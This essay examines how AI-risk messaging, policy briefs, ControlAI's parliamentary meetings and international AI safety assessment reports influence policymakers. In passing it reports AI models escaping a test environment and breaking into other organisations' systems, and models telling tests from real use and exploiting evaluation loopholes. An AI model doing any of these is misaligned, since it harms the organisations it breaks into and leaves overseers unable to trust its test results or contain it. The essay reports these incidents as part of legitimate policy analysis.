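The FrameWorks Institute ran the largest tests of wording about AI itself, surveying 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, according to its methods supplement. Reading that humans are involved at every stage lowered people's agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% or 6%, depending on the version. The metaphor of AI as an "echo" of society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by only 1.75%, compared with 6.5% when the text also described how AI serves powerful people. The added argument may therefore have had a larger effect than the metaphor. The comparison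 group read nothing, so the surveys can't separate the effect of a metaphor from that of the explanation around it. The surveys are also dated, because ChatGPT came out while they were under way.

The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer process for identifying patterns in large amounts of data, and then adding that it isn't aware or conscious as humans are. In interviews and focus groups, people who had feared that AI might take over seemed reassured by the second part. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it wants people to concentrate on bias and other social harms. But a system doesn't need to be conscious to pursue the wrong goal, as the game-playing agent that ran past the coin shows. Readers may conclude from the definition that loss of control is impossible, which it doesn't establish. The definition also leaves out AI agents, which do more than identify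 patterns.

### Saying where an analogy stops

Maas, who doesn't think there is one correct metaphor for AI, suggests asking which features each metaphor highlights, which it hides, what other comparison was available, and what each comparison would mean for regulation. The same questions can be asked of labels such as "kill switch", which featured in the fight over SB 1047. The answers are most useful to policymakers when they appear next to the analogy.

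The argument about high-risk industries could then read:

> The developer of a frontier model should have to show a regulator the results of agreed safety tests before release, as an aircraft maker does. But a model, unlike an aircraft, has no fixed use, and passing the tests would not guarantee that it is safe.

This is a weaker requirement than proof of safety, but a company could comply with it. A lawmaker who disagrees can see what to dispute, such as who would agree on the tests or which models the rule should cover. A speaker with room for only one sentence should ask for the tests and leave out the aircraft comparison.

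## What briefs, stories and meetings change in policymakers

An accurate, well-worded brief may still change nothing. In *What is the impact of a policy brief?*, Masset, Gaarder and colleagues (2013) pointed out that briefs were popular although nobody had evidence that they changed beliefs. They argue that policymakers must read research, understand it and revise their beliefs before it can change policy. Those three steps and any resulting action are the four outcomes to look for.

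One outcome doesn't guarantee the next. An aide may open an email but delete it after one line, or understand a test result but distrust it. People also skip steps, as when a member backs a bill because a trusted colleague does. The table shows which outcomes the main studies measured.

| What policymakers received | Outcome | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails on AI policy | Opening | Clicks on links, webinar registration and attendance |
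| Briefs on zoning and obesity | Understanding and action | Readers' own ratings of clarity, and whether they expected to use the brief |
| A brief on farming and child nutrition | Belief and action | Opinions before and after, and actions that readers reported |
| Research on charter schools | Belief and action | Predictions before, just after and six weeks later, and a ranking of policy priorities |
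| Meetings about extinction risk from AI | Action | Signatures on a statement, and later activity in Parliament |

### Who clicks on an email about AI

The only large experiment on AI policy in this group measured the earliest outcome. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, others gave factual information with fact sheets, and the control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type had two versions, one about economic and geopolitical competition and one about ethics and social effects.

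Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control messages, and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in 100 offices had responded to a control message, about 13 in 100 would have responded to either expert information or a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well, whatever the legislator's party.

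A click shows that someone in the office was interested enough to open the link. Because the messages were randomly assigned to offices, the extra clicks are good evidence that the content made a difference. But they don't show whether the member or an aide clicked, whether that person read on, or what they thought of it. An opponent of AI regulation might click to find out what to argue against. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but people can sit through one without learning or agreeing with anything. Schiff and Schiff wrote in a blog post that stories were "at least as persuasive as expert information", but the experiment didn't test persuasion.

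Offices in well-resourced legislatures engaged with the emails much more than those in legislatures that meet for only a month a year. Emails are cheap to send, but they seem to work worst where people have the least access to other information. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were also more likely to respond. The emails went out about a year before ChatGPT appeared, when legislators got fewer emails about AI, so the same messages might do worse today.

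### When a story is a weaker reason to act

*Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (2024) reports a trial in which 331 elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships each read one of four briefs on how zoning rules could help prevent obesity. One summarised the evidence in plain language, one told stories about people living in differently zoned areas, one used figures and graphics to make the risks clear, and one combined the stories with the risk figures.

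Most officials found their brief easy to understand (87%) and believable (77%), and 42% said they were likely to use it. No version did significantly better on any of these ratings. The survey didn't test whether officials understood the brief or check later whether they used it. Officials spent a median of 8.4 minutes on the brief and the questions together. Only about 4% of the 7,950 people invited finished the survey, and they were probably more interested than the rest.

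The abstract omits one difference between the versions. People who read the plain summary were more likely to agree that it gave local governments a strong reason to act (58.5%, compared with 31.7% of those who read the stories; p = 0.004). The researchers compared seven ratings, so one difference could be due to chance, but this one would remain significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

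Stories may therefore be better at getting attention than at justifying a decision. This is a guess, because the emails and the briefs covered different subjects and went to different kinds of officials. If it is right, a brief on warm-sounding chatbots could open with one case of bad medical advice and then give the rise in error rates.

According to the abstract, officials who valued local data were also "over seven times more likely" to use the brief. That figure is an odds ratio presented as a likelihood, as in Peters and Chin-Yee's abstract. Its confidence interval runs from 1.86 to 52.57, so the true ratio could be much smaller. Still, 92% of the officials called data on their own area important in deciding what to work on. Alignment research can't easily provide such data, because a test of a model gives the same result in every district. Someone explaining the research can at least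 find out whether the local hospital or council uses that model.

### Forming an opinion and changing one

Masset and colleagues tested a five-page brief on whether farming projects, such as home gardens, improve the nutrition of poor children. They emailed more than 75,000 people on development mailing lists, and 807 joined. One group received the brief alone. Two others received the brief with an opinion piece, credited to a well-known expert, Lawrence Haddad, in one group and to an ordinary research fellow in the other. The fourth group received a brief on an unrelated subject.

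The brief helped some readers who had no opinion form one, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed the beliefs of readers who already had one. The effect was clearest for biofortification (breeding crops to contain more nutrients), which was less familiar than home gardens. If the same is true of AI, an early brief on an unfamiliar subject such as propensity evaluations could matter more than a later one that tries to change settled opinions.

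About half the participants had dropped out by the first follow-up survey and about 70% by the last, three months later. Dropout rates were similar in all four groups, so comparing the groups is still fair, but the people who stayed may be unusual. For this reason, a reviewer of the trial calls the results interesting rather than convincing in the World Bank's *Do policy briefs change beliefs*. Many participants were also not policymakers in any strong sense, since half rated their own influence on government decisions about farming and nutrition at 2 or less out of 10 (Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues, 2012, *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make?*).

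The study is also only limited evidence that briefs don't change existing beliefs. About 100 people remained in each group, so a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.4 standard deviations and would probably have missed smaller ones. The brief also gave readers little reason to change their minds, because it reported that the studies were few and often weak. Beynon and colleagues accept that a brief with a firmer conclusion might have had a larger effect.

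The opinion piece had no detectable effect on readers' beliefs, but it did affect what they reported doing. *Passing on the Hot Potato* (Beynon, Gaarder and colleagues, 2012), by the same team, concludes that a brief has no linear effect on its readers. People might pass a document to a colleague without having made up their own minds. An earlier question about what readers intended to do may have encouraged them to act or to exaggerate their self-reported actions. The team tried to catch boasting by asking whether participants knew of Anthony Sturman, an expert it had invented. Between 3% and 6% of each group said they did.

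### Why the method belongs in the brief

Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, ran a larger trial with fewer dropouts. In it, 2,079 employees of US state and local education agencies predicted how much charter schools (publicly funded schools run independently) would improve mathematics scores in a city described to them. On average they expected almost no effect, about 0.03 standard deviations.

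Nakajima then randomly divided them into four groups. The first received no information, and the second saw a forecast by other education policymakers. The third saw researchers' estimate of 0.25 standard deviations, with a range from 0.16 to 0.34. The fourth saw the same estimate with a short, accessible explanation of how researchers had used lotteries for school places to produce it. All four groups could then revise their predictions.

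Nakajima measured how far each group moved towards the information it received:

new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × new information

A *w* of 0 means that people ignored the information, and a *w* of 1 means that they adopted it completely.

| Group | *w* straight away | *w* after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate alone | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Researchers' estimate with an explanation of the method | 34.3% | 20.2% |

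At first the explanation did not seem to help. Six weeks later, a typical participant who had started at 0.03 would have been back at about 0.05 after seeing the number alone, but at about 0.07 after also seeing the explanation. A survey on the day of a briefing would have missed this difference. When Nakajima asked participants what had informed their views on charter schools, 34.6% of the group given the explanation mentioned research, compared with 18% of the group given no information.

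The explanation did not change what participants recommended. Nakajima asked them to rank the most pressing education issues in their area and said their agency would consider the answers. Those who had read the explanation ranked charter schools no higher than the other participants did. This is a demanding test, though, since someone can learn that charter schools raise scores and still think another problem is more urgent.

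The participants came from an organisation that offers professional training, so they may be keener to learn than most officials, and they already knew about charter schools. The result still supports using two or three sentences of a brief to explain the method, such as how METR arrived at its time horizons.

Nakajima also found that education officials preferred studies with more pupils and more sites, but had no clear preference for a randomised experiment over a simple comparison of pupils in different schools. Readers like these may be more impressed by a test of 50 models than by a smaller test with a proper comparison group. A writer who wants them to value the comparison group should explain what could have gone wrong without it.

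### How ControlAI runs a meeting

People who work on policy often prefer meetings to documents. Beynon and colleagues cite a survey in Africa, Latin America and Asia in which respondents rated policy briefs among the least useful sources and preferred in-person events and advice from individual experts. These preferences don't show which sources change people's minds. No trial comparable to Nakajima's has tested meetings about AI risk, so the best evidence of their effect is the record of a campaign.

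ControlAI started with no contacts in the UK Parliament and wrote to members without being introduced. Of the 140 introductory briefings that García Martínez gave, 126 were for parliamentarians and 14 were for staff alone. Meetings typically took about 45 minutes.

García Martínez advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", because listeners will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the standing to convince them. She starts by showing the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She also brings opinion polls and press articles to show that the public cares. She uses little technical detail, replaces terms such as "frontier systems" with plain explanations, and ends by asking the member to back ControlAI's own statement.

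Starting with famous names is sensible when the listener has little time and the speaker has no scientific authority. But it encourages parliamentarians to accept the claim before hearing any reason for it, and a list of signatories leaves out the experts who disagree. Some parliamentarians objected that company heads exaggerate the dangers to attract investment. García Martínez answers that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars to do the same. This is a good reply to the objection about motives, but it doesn't help parliamentarians judge how large the risk is.

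In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a member of the House of Lords, makes his case largely by citing the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the head of MI5 and the UK AI Security Institute. These names are easy to remember and repeat, but a short opinion piece can't show how well he understands the underlying research.

### What a signature means

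About a third of the first parliamentarians García Martínez met agreed to support the statement, although staff and MPs had told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She sees a public stance as a "tangible, verifiable signal" that parliamentarians understand the issue and care about it.

A parliamentarian could sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* without believing that AI poses an extinction risk. The statement first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing that risk a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. It then asserts that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Someone could sign because the government had broken a promise, or because of security worries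 unrelated to extinction.

Later signatures may be even weaker evidence of understanding. García Martínez reports that support grew steadily up to about 40 or 50 names and then faster, as supporters introduced their colleagues and members saw people they trusted getting involved. Parliamentary campaigns usually succeed this way, but members can follow a colleague without understanding the research. ControlAI could test signatories' understanding by asking them, a few weeks after they sign, to explain in their own words why a company might lose control of a model.

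By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 in the House of Commons or the House of Lords and 32 in the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion website. In their count, about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when ControlAI met them went on to support it. At that rate, the 160 or so meetings would have produced only about 78 signatures. The other supporters probably include members who signed without a meeting, so briefings may account for well under 125 signatures. Members who agree to meet a campaign group are also likely to be more sympathetic than those who don't reply.

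lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest. The closest match, Zero Hour, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate bill. But its supporters backed a specific bill, while ControlAI's supported a general statement. Other comparisons are looser still, such as a Greenpeace campaign that collected pledges from voters. The two writers belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclose both facts.

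### How much of the later activity ControlAI caused

Parliament became much more active on the subject after the briefings. In December 2025 MPs called in debates and articles for a ban on superintelligence, and in January 2026 members of the House of Lords discussed it in two debates. In March a group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

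ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence followed on 8 September. A week later, Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, and that the government considered a ban the wrong approach. The bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but Mondaq thought it was unlikely to get much further without government backing.

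In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, the group's head, Andrea Miotti, claims that its work led to the Lords debates and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The claim about the debates is plausible, since few other groups were asking members to discuss superintelligence. García Martínez names other influences, including sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development.

ControlAI's part in the activity of autumn 2026 is much harder to isolate. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic then found that its own models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) presents the British bill as following these incidents. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) likewise links the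 bill and a similar American one to fears of systems escaping human control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti himself gives much of the credit to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and whose warning, Miotti writes, woke up lawmakers around the world.

Some politicians acted without saying whether they thought the danger was real. The Labour MP Darren Jones called for the United Nations to intervene and argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. He did roughly what a campaigner would want, but that doesn't show he was persuaded of extinction risk.

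ControlAI's campaign has no control group, so nobody can tell how many members would have signed or spoken anyway. A randomized experiment is possible. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) randomly assigned state legislators to receive research on pending proposals and studied their support for those proposals. ControlAI could have drawn lots to decide which members to approach first, then compared the speeches and votes of those it had briefed with those of members still waiting. Members talk to one another, which would blur the comparison, but it would still be better than counting signatures.

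Support among backbenchers also gives little direct control over policy. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 314 AI-related meetings with ministers at the UK's technology department between late 2024 and the end of 2025, in which industry voices outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. ControlAI had none of those meetings, though it did brief the Prime Minister's office. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He attributed that assessment to the AI Security Institute, but said the institute was not certain of it.

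## How scientific assessment reports on AI are made

Governments commission assessment reports so that they can all work from the same account of the evidence. In these reports a panel of experts sums up a whole body of research, whereas a briefing or a system card gives one organisation's account. The best-known assessment report on AI is the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for it at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the British hosts commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the IPCC, the climate research panel, as the inspiration. But he has far more power over the wording than any scientist at the IPCC, where governments approve the most widely read pages line by line.

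### Who writes the report and who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) contains the original rules, which give the chair the final say on scope, choice of writers and wording. Governments nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and secretariat try to bring the panel to agreement, and if that fails, the chair decides. A member who still objects to the near-final text can ask for a footnote or appendix that records the objection.

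A team of more than 30 people wrote the drafts for the 2026 edition, and outside specialists read the early ones. The team then sent a combined draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from civil society and from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose products the report assesses. Bengio and colleagues state that they incorporated comments "where appropriate", so the companies couldn't remove sentences they objected to.

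The chair's opinions matter because the chair has so much power over the report. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and a sceptic could fairly ask whether his views affect what the report includes. The rules partly address this by requiring experts with a range of views. The 2026 contributors include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did.

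Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. The United States was not among them, although its vice-president attended the Bletchley summit. American researchers and companies still took part, but the US government has less reason than the other governments to treat the findings as its own.

Descriptions of the report tend to exaggerate its authority. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, writes that the first edition had "the endorsement of 30 nations", although the governments nominated reviewers, which is not the same as endorsing the report. A post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, credits the second edition to more than 100 authors, but that figure includes all the experts who contributed,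 most of them as reviewers or advisers.

The secretariat consists of staff from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models and so helps to run a report that assesses how well such tests work. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the report has a long-term international host.

No edition may make policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues can therefore write that most companies' risk management is voluntary and that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law, but not that other jurisdictions should do the same.

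### What changed between the editions

An interim version came out in May 2024, six months after the summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. A critical response by Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, lists the risks in the first edition, and the second edition's table of contents shows which of them remained.

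| Type of risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical attacks | The same four, with more on crime |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, the global research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

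Bengio narrowed the report's scope after consultation, partly because a new UN panel was going to cover the wider effects, so the missing risks had not necessarily become less worrying. The 2026 edition also uses scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute to describe what AI might be able to do by 2030.

### One finding in shorter and shorter versions

The chapters of the 2026 edition fill about 130 pages. People who won't read them can turn to a 20-page Extended Summary for Policymakers, a three-page executive summary or a one-page list of key developments. Every shorter version has to leave out some conditions, and METR's work on time horizons shows which ones tend to be omitted.

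METR's 80% time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 27 minutes. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If they had METR's 80% horizon in mind, as the figure suggests, then "reliably" means that one attempt in five fails. The sentence does keep two important conditions, that the claim covers only "some" tasks and that their length is measured in human time. The executive summary's section on capabilities omits the number but keeps the warning that systems struggle to recover from basic errors in longer tasks.

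The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) summarized the same line of research differently. Its executive summary cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that the best systems can "accomplish" had been doubling every four to seven months. The panel adds that if this continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The summary leaves out the success rate, so a reader can't tell whether "accomplish" means half the time or nearly always. Adding the three words "half the time" would have made this clear.

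### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence dilemma as a choice between two mistakes, acting too early and waiting too long. Deciding whether to require a particular safety test by law before release carries both risks. They report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A law requiring today's test might therefore make companies keep running it after it had stopped revealing anything. But without any required test, a company might release a model with a dangerous capability that nobody had looked for.

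A government facing this dilemma has options between acting fully now and waiting for more evidence. It can start with a measure that is easy to repeal, such as a duty to report incidents, and leave licensing until it knows more. It can fund research to get evidence sooner. It can also use "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance to take a specific precaution if a model reaches a set level of capability, though someone still has to choose that level. None of these options removes the dilemma, but each reduces the harm a wrong decision would do.

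The evidence dilemma does not apply equally to every risk. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, describes the science on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse as comparatively mature. It says that common standards, wider adoption and safeguards that users can't remove are still missing. A minister who cited the dilemma to delay action on these images would be misusing it.

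Others have also dropped half of the idea when repeating it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes the dilemma from the 2026 safety report, but in its executive summary it warns only that the evidence may come too late. Its chapter on governance mentions decisions made with too little scientific grounding, but not the harm that a bad early rule could do. When the panel presented its work in July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). As a political leader, Guterres is free to draw that conclusion, but an aide who had heard only the later versions would think that the scientists had identified only a reason to hurry.

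### How the writers express doubt and disagreement

The rules for the safety report require the writers to say where experts agree, where and why they disagree, and how the cited evidence is limited. The result isn't always useful to readers. In the 2026 executive summary, Bengio and colleagues say that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. The statement is honest, but it rules out almost nothing and gives no probability for any of the three outcomes.

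The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handles one disagreement better. It states that scientists can't yet say with confidence whether the time AI saves on individual tasks will add up to growth across the whole economy, and explains that forecasts differ because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how much new work it will create. A finance ministry can act on this explanation, for example by tracking adoption. The panel lists gaps in the evidence in seven areas, including this one.

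Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, told reporters that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. This protects the report from accusations of alarmism, but readers can't tell whether the panel left out a claim because the evidence was poor or because a few members objected. The safety report's rules allow footnotes recording dissent, which let readers see where members disagreed.

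### What governments approve at the IPCC

The United Nations established the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and ways to limit it. According to Bommasani, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau then selects authors for their expertise while balancing region, gender and discipline. The authors settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting. If they can't agree, they describe the competing views or use calibrated language (set terms for degrees of certainty), which many readers misinterpret. Several rounds of outside review follow.

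Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room, until everyone accepts the text. This gives governments a sense of ownership, and a minister can't easily dismiss a sentence in climate negotiations after their own officials agreed to it. Bommasani notes that the IPCC's assessments have been closely tied to international agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, though many other pressures also contributed to those treaties.

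One drawback is that the process is slow. The IPCC published six assessments in its first 37 years, or about one every six years. On that schedule, a report begun when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 would appear at the end of 2028. Decisions about the process are slow too. An addendum to the IPCC's *Review of Principles* records that delegations disagreed over whether to review the panel's procedures, and some objected that there was too little time before the next round of approval meetings. The delegations then formed a "huddle" to discuss whether to form a task group.

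Approval can also make a summary less informative. In 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' greenhouse gas emissions by national income, because the grouping had implications for who should pay. The information stayed in the full report, which fewer people read. A summary of an AI report would face similar pressure over any sentence that singled out American or Chinese companies.

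Line-by-line approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. According to the IPCC's *Review of Principles*, media scrutiny of errors in its fourth assessment led to an independent review and to changes in how the IPCC prepares reports, evaluates uncertainty and corrects mistakes. The best-known error, a claim that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, was in a chapter that governments had not approved line by line.

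The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that a separate advisory council review the UN panel's annual report, as a compromise between scientific independence and political legitimacy. For now, speed seems more valuable than government approval. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) credited the British-led report with accomplishing a great deal in a short time, and the report could not have appeared within six months of the summit if 30 governments had needed to accept every word.

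### The Singapore Consensus and the UN panel

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out what researchers should study next. It came out of an April 2025 conference planned by a committee of eight scientists, most of them from universities in the United States, China and Singapore. Contributors gave their views as individuals. People can agree on research priorities more easily than on how dangerous AI is or what the law should require. For example, someone who doubts that AI could escape human control can still support research into whether it could.

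The second edition followed a conference in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. The first edition covered three areas of research: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling systems after release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth, societal resilience, because growing misuse had shown that prevention alone was not enough. They also wrote a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

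The second edition's main report groups research by technical method, but a useful separate note for policy staff regroups it by policy area, such as child safety or cyber misuse, and starts each area with what is at stake. The note usually explains an idea before naming it. For example, it describes methods that durably remove dangerous knowledge from published models, with tests to confirm that nobody can easily train it back in, and only then gives the term "tamper resistant unlearning". Officials can follow the section numbers back to the technical text.

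Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say their report is "not a policy document". But they also write that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers, which is a view about policy, even if most readers would share it.

The UN panel has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly set it up in 2025, and its 40 members come from 37 countries. They serve three-year terms, independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The report covers much of what the safety report dropped, including human rights, culture and the environment, but not military uses, which the General Assembly excluded. The panel plans short briefs on pressing subjects,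 and its next annual report is due in time for the second dialogue in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

No government approves the text, and no member has to endorse every point in it. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel doesn't settle how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. The panel states in its disclaimer that members serve in a personal capacity and controlled the content, but this doesn't prove that the panel is independent. The list of members at the front gives their countries but omits their employers, which would be more useful to a reader worried about industry influence.

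The panel is also supposed to avoid prescribing policy, but at one point it comes close. It says continued talks between developers, governments and scientists are critical, and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting them. The idea may be sensible, but the UN created the panel, so the panel is not a neutral judge of it.

These three assessments are also not independent. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are members of the UN panel and advised on the 2026 safety report. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann worked on both the safety report and the Singapore Consensus. This overlap is common in a young field and helps the groups divide the work, but a speechwriter shouldn't cite all three as separate confirmations of the same claim.

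### Objections to the reports

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe argues that the writers misunderstand what safety is. He draws on system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied hazards in software-controlled systems for decades. Its central idea is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the software, the people who use it and the organisation around them, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system.

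In a case from the UN report, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A test of the model would record a translation error, but whether the error hurts a patient depends on whether a bilingual nurse checks the message, how rushed the clinic is, and who is responsible for complaints. Dobbe thinks researchers who concentrate on technical fixes to the model will keep missing these causes of harm. He also faults the first edition for not explaining how its writers chose which risks to include.

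Dobbe acknowledges that the first edition discusses system safety, competition between companies, and the gap between what developers know and what governments know. He complains that the point about system safety is missing from its "executive summary and recommendations". The report makes no recommendations, so his wording shows that even a close reader can mistake its findings for advice.

Later assessments have moved partly in his direction. The 2026 safety report has a section on societal resilience and lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that evaluators must test the deployed system, with its tools, environment and users, and not the model alone. But the safety report's narrower scope goes against his wish for a broader account of harm. His approach is also hard to apply to open-weight models. Engineers can analyse the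 hazards of a clinic because they know what happens there, but the developer of an open-weight model can't know every place where people will use it. Dobbe concludes from this that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. Someone who accepts his analysis of the clinic could still find that conclusion too strong, since tests of a model can reveal some dangers before anyone deploys it.

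Bommasani distinguishes three steps: producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a consensus about what it means. He thinks the safety report does the second well but that nobody is doing the third. He proposes NeurIPS for that step. It is the leading AI research conference and had more than 16,000 attendees in 2024. He argues that consensus needs a fair and inclusive process run by scientists, and that the international AI summits are too political to provide one. As evidence, he contrasts Vice-President Kamala Harris, who spoke at the 2023 summit about addressing the full range of AI risks, with her successor J.D. Vance, who said in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

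Bommasani helped write both editions of the safety report. He answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by pointing out that a consensus can include a record of their disagreements. He also admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, and suggests managing this with conflict-of-interest rules. A harder problem is that machine-learning researchers can judge whether a safeguard resists attack but have no special knowledge of labour markets, liability law or virology. Relying on one technical conference would worsen the narrowness that Dobbe criticises. Bommasani wrote his proposal before the UN panel existed, and the panel now does part of what he wanted, since its mandate includes documenting scientific consensus and disagreement.

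A third complaint is that a report without recommendations doesn't help officials with the hard part, which is deciding what to do. An official who has read 130 pages on AI risk still has to decide whether to require tests, and may adopt the first recommendation offered for lack of an alternative. The usual defence is that leaving out recommendations keeps governments with opposing interests, including China's and Britain's, involved in the same project.

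The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's own findings provide a better defence for not ranking policy measures. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that people rarely measure their real-world effects. No panel could responsibly rank measures on so little evidence, but it could set out what each would cost and what would have to be true for it to work, while still leaving the choice to governments.

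### Signs that governments use the reports

Members of the safety report's advisory panel are also responsible for promoting its findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the panel. For example, the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member, Liming Zhu of the national science agency, and the Australian organisations that contributed. The UN panel cites the safety report repeatedly, and in doing so brought the evidence dilemma to all 193 UN member states.

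These are signs of circulation, but they don't show that any government wrote a rule differently because of a finding. Even if a report influences the people drafting a law, the law will show little evidence of that influence when the report makes no recommendations.

Politicians may also use such a report to raise subjects it doesn't emphasise. In a foreword to the 2026 safety report, India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, welcomed its attention to model evaluations and if-then commitments. He added that for India and the global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The 2025 edition had a section on the global divide in AI research, but the 2026 edition doesn't.

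## How red-teaming and model evaluation changed meaning in law

Drafters of rules for frontier models have borrowed two research terms, *red-teaming* and *model evaluation*. Researchers use both for ways of learning about a model, but in a law they have to describe a duty that a company can meet or breach. Those duties vary widely, from reporting old test results to hiring an auditor who may never test the model.

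### From the Soviet Union to chatbots

The idea behind red-teaming is centuries old and comes from warfare and religion. By the 1960s the US military was using "red teams" to model Soviet behaviour, while a "blue team" represented the United States, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). The red team therefore had a particular opponent in mind, with its own aims and resources.

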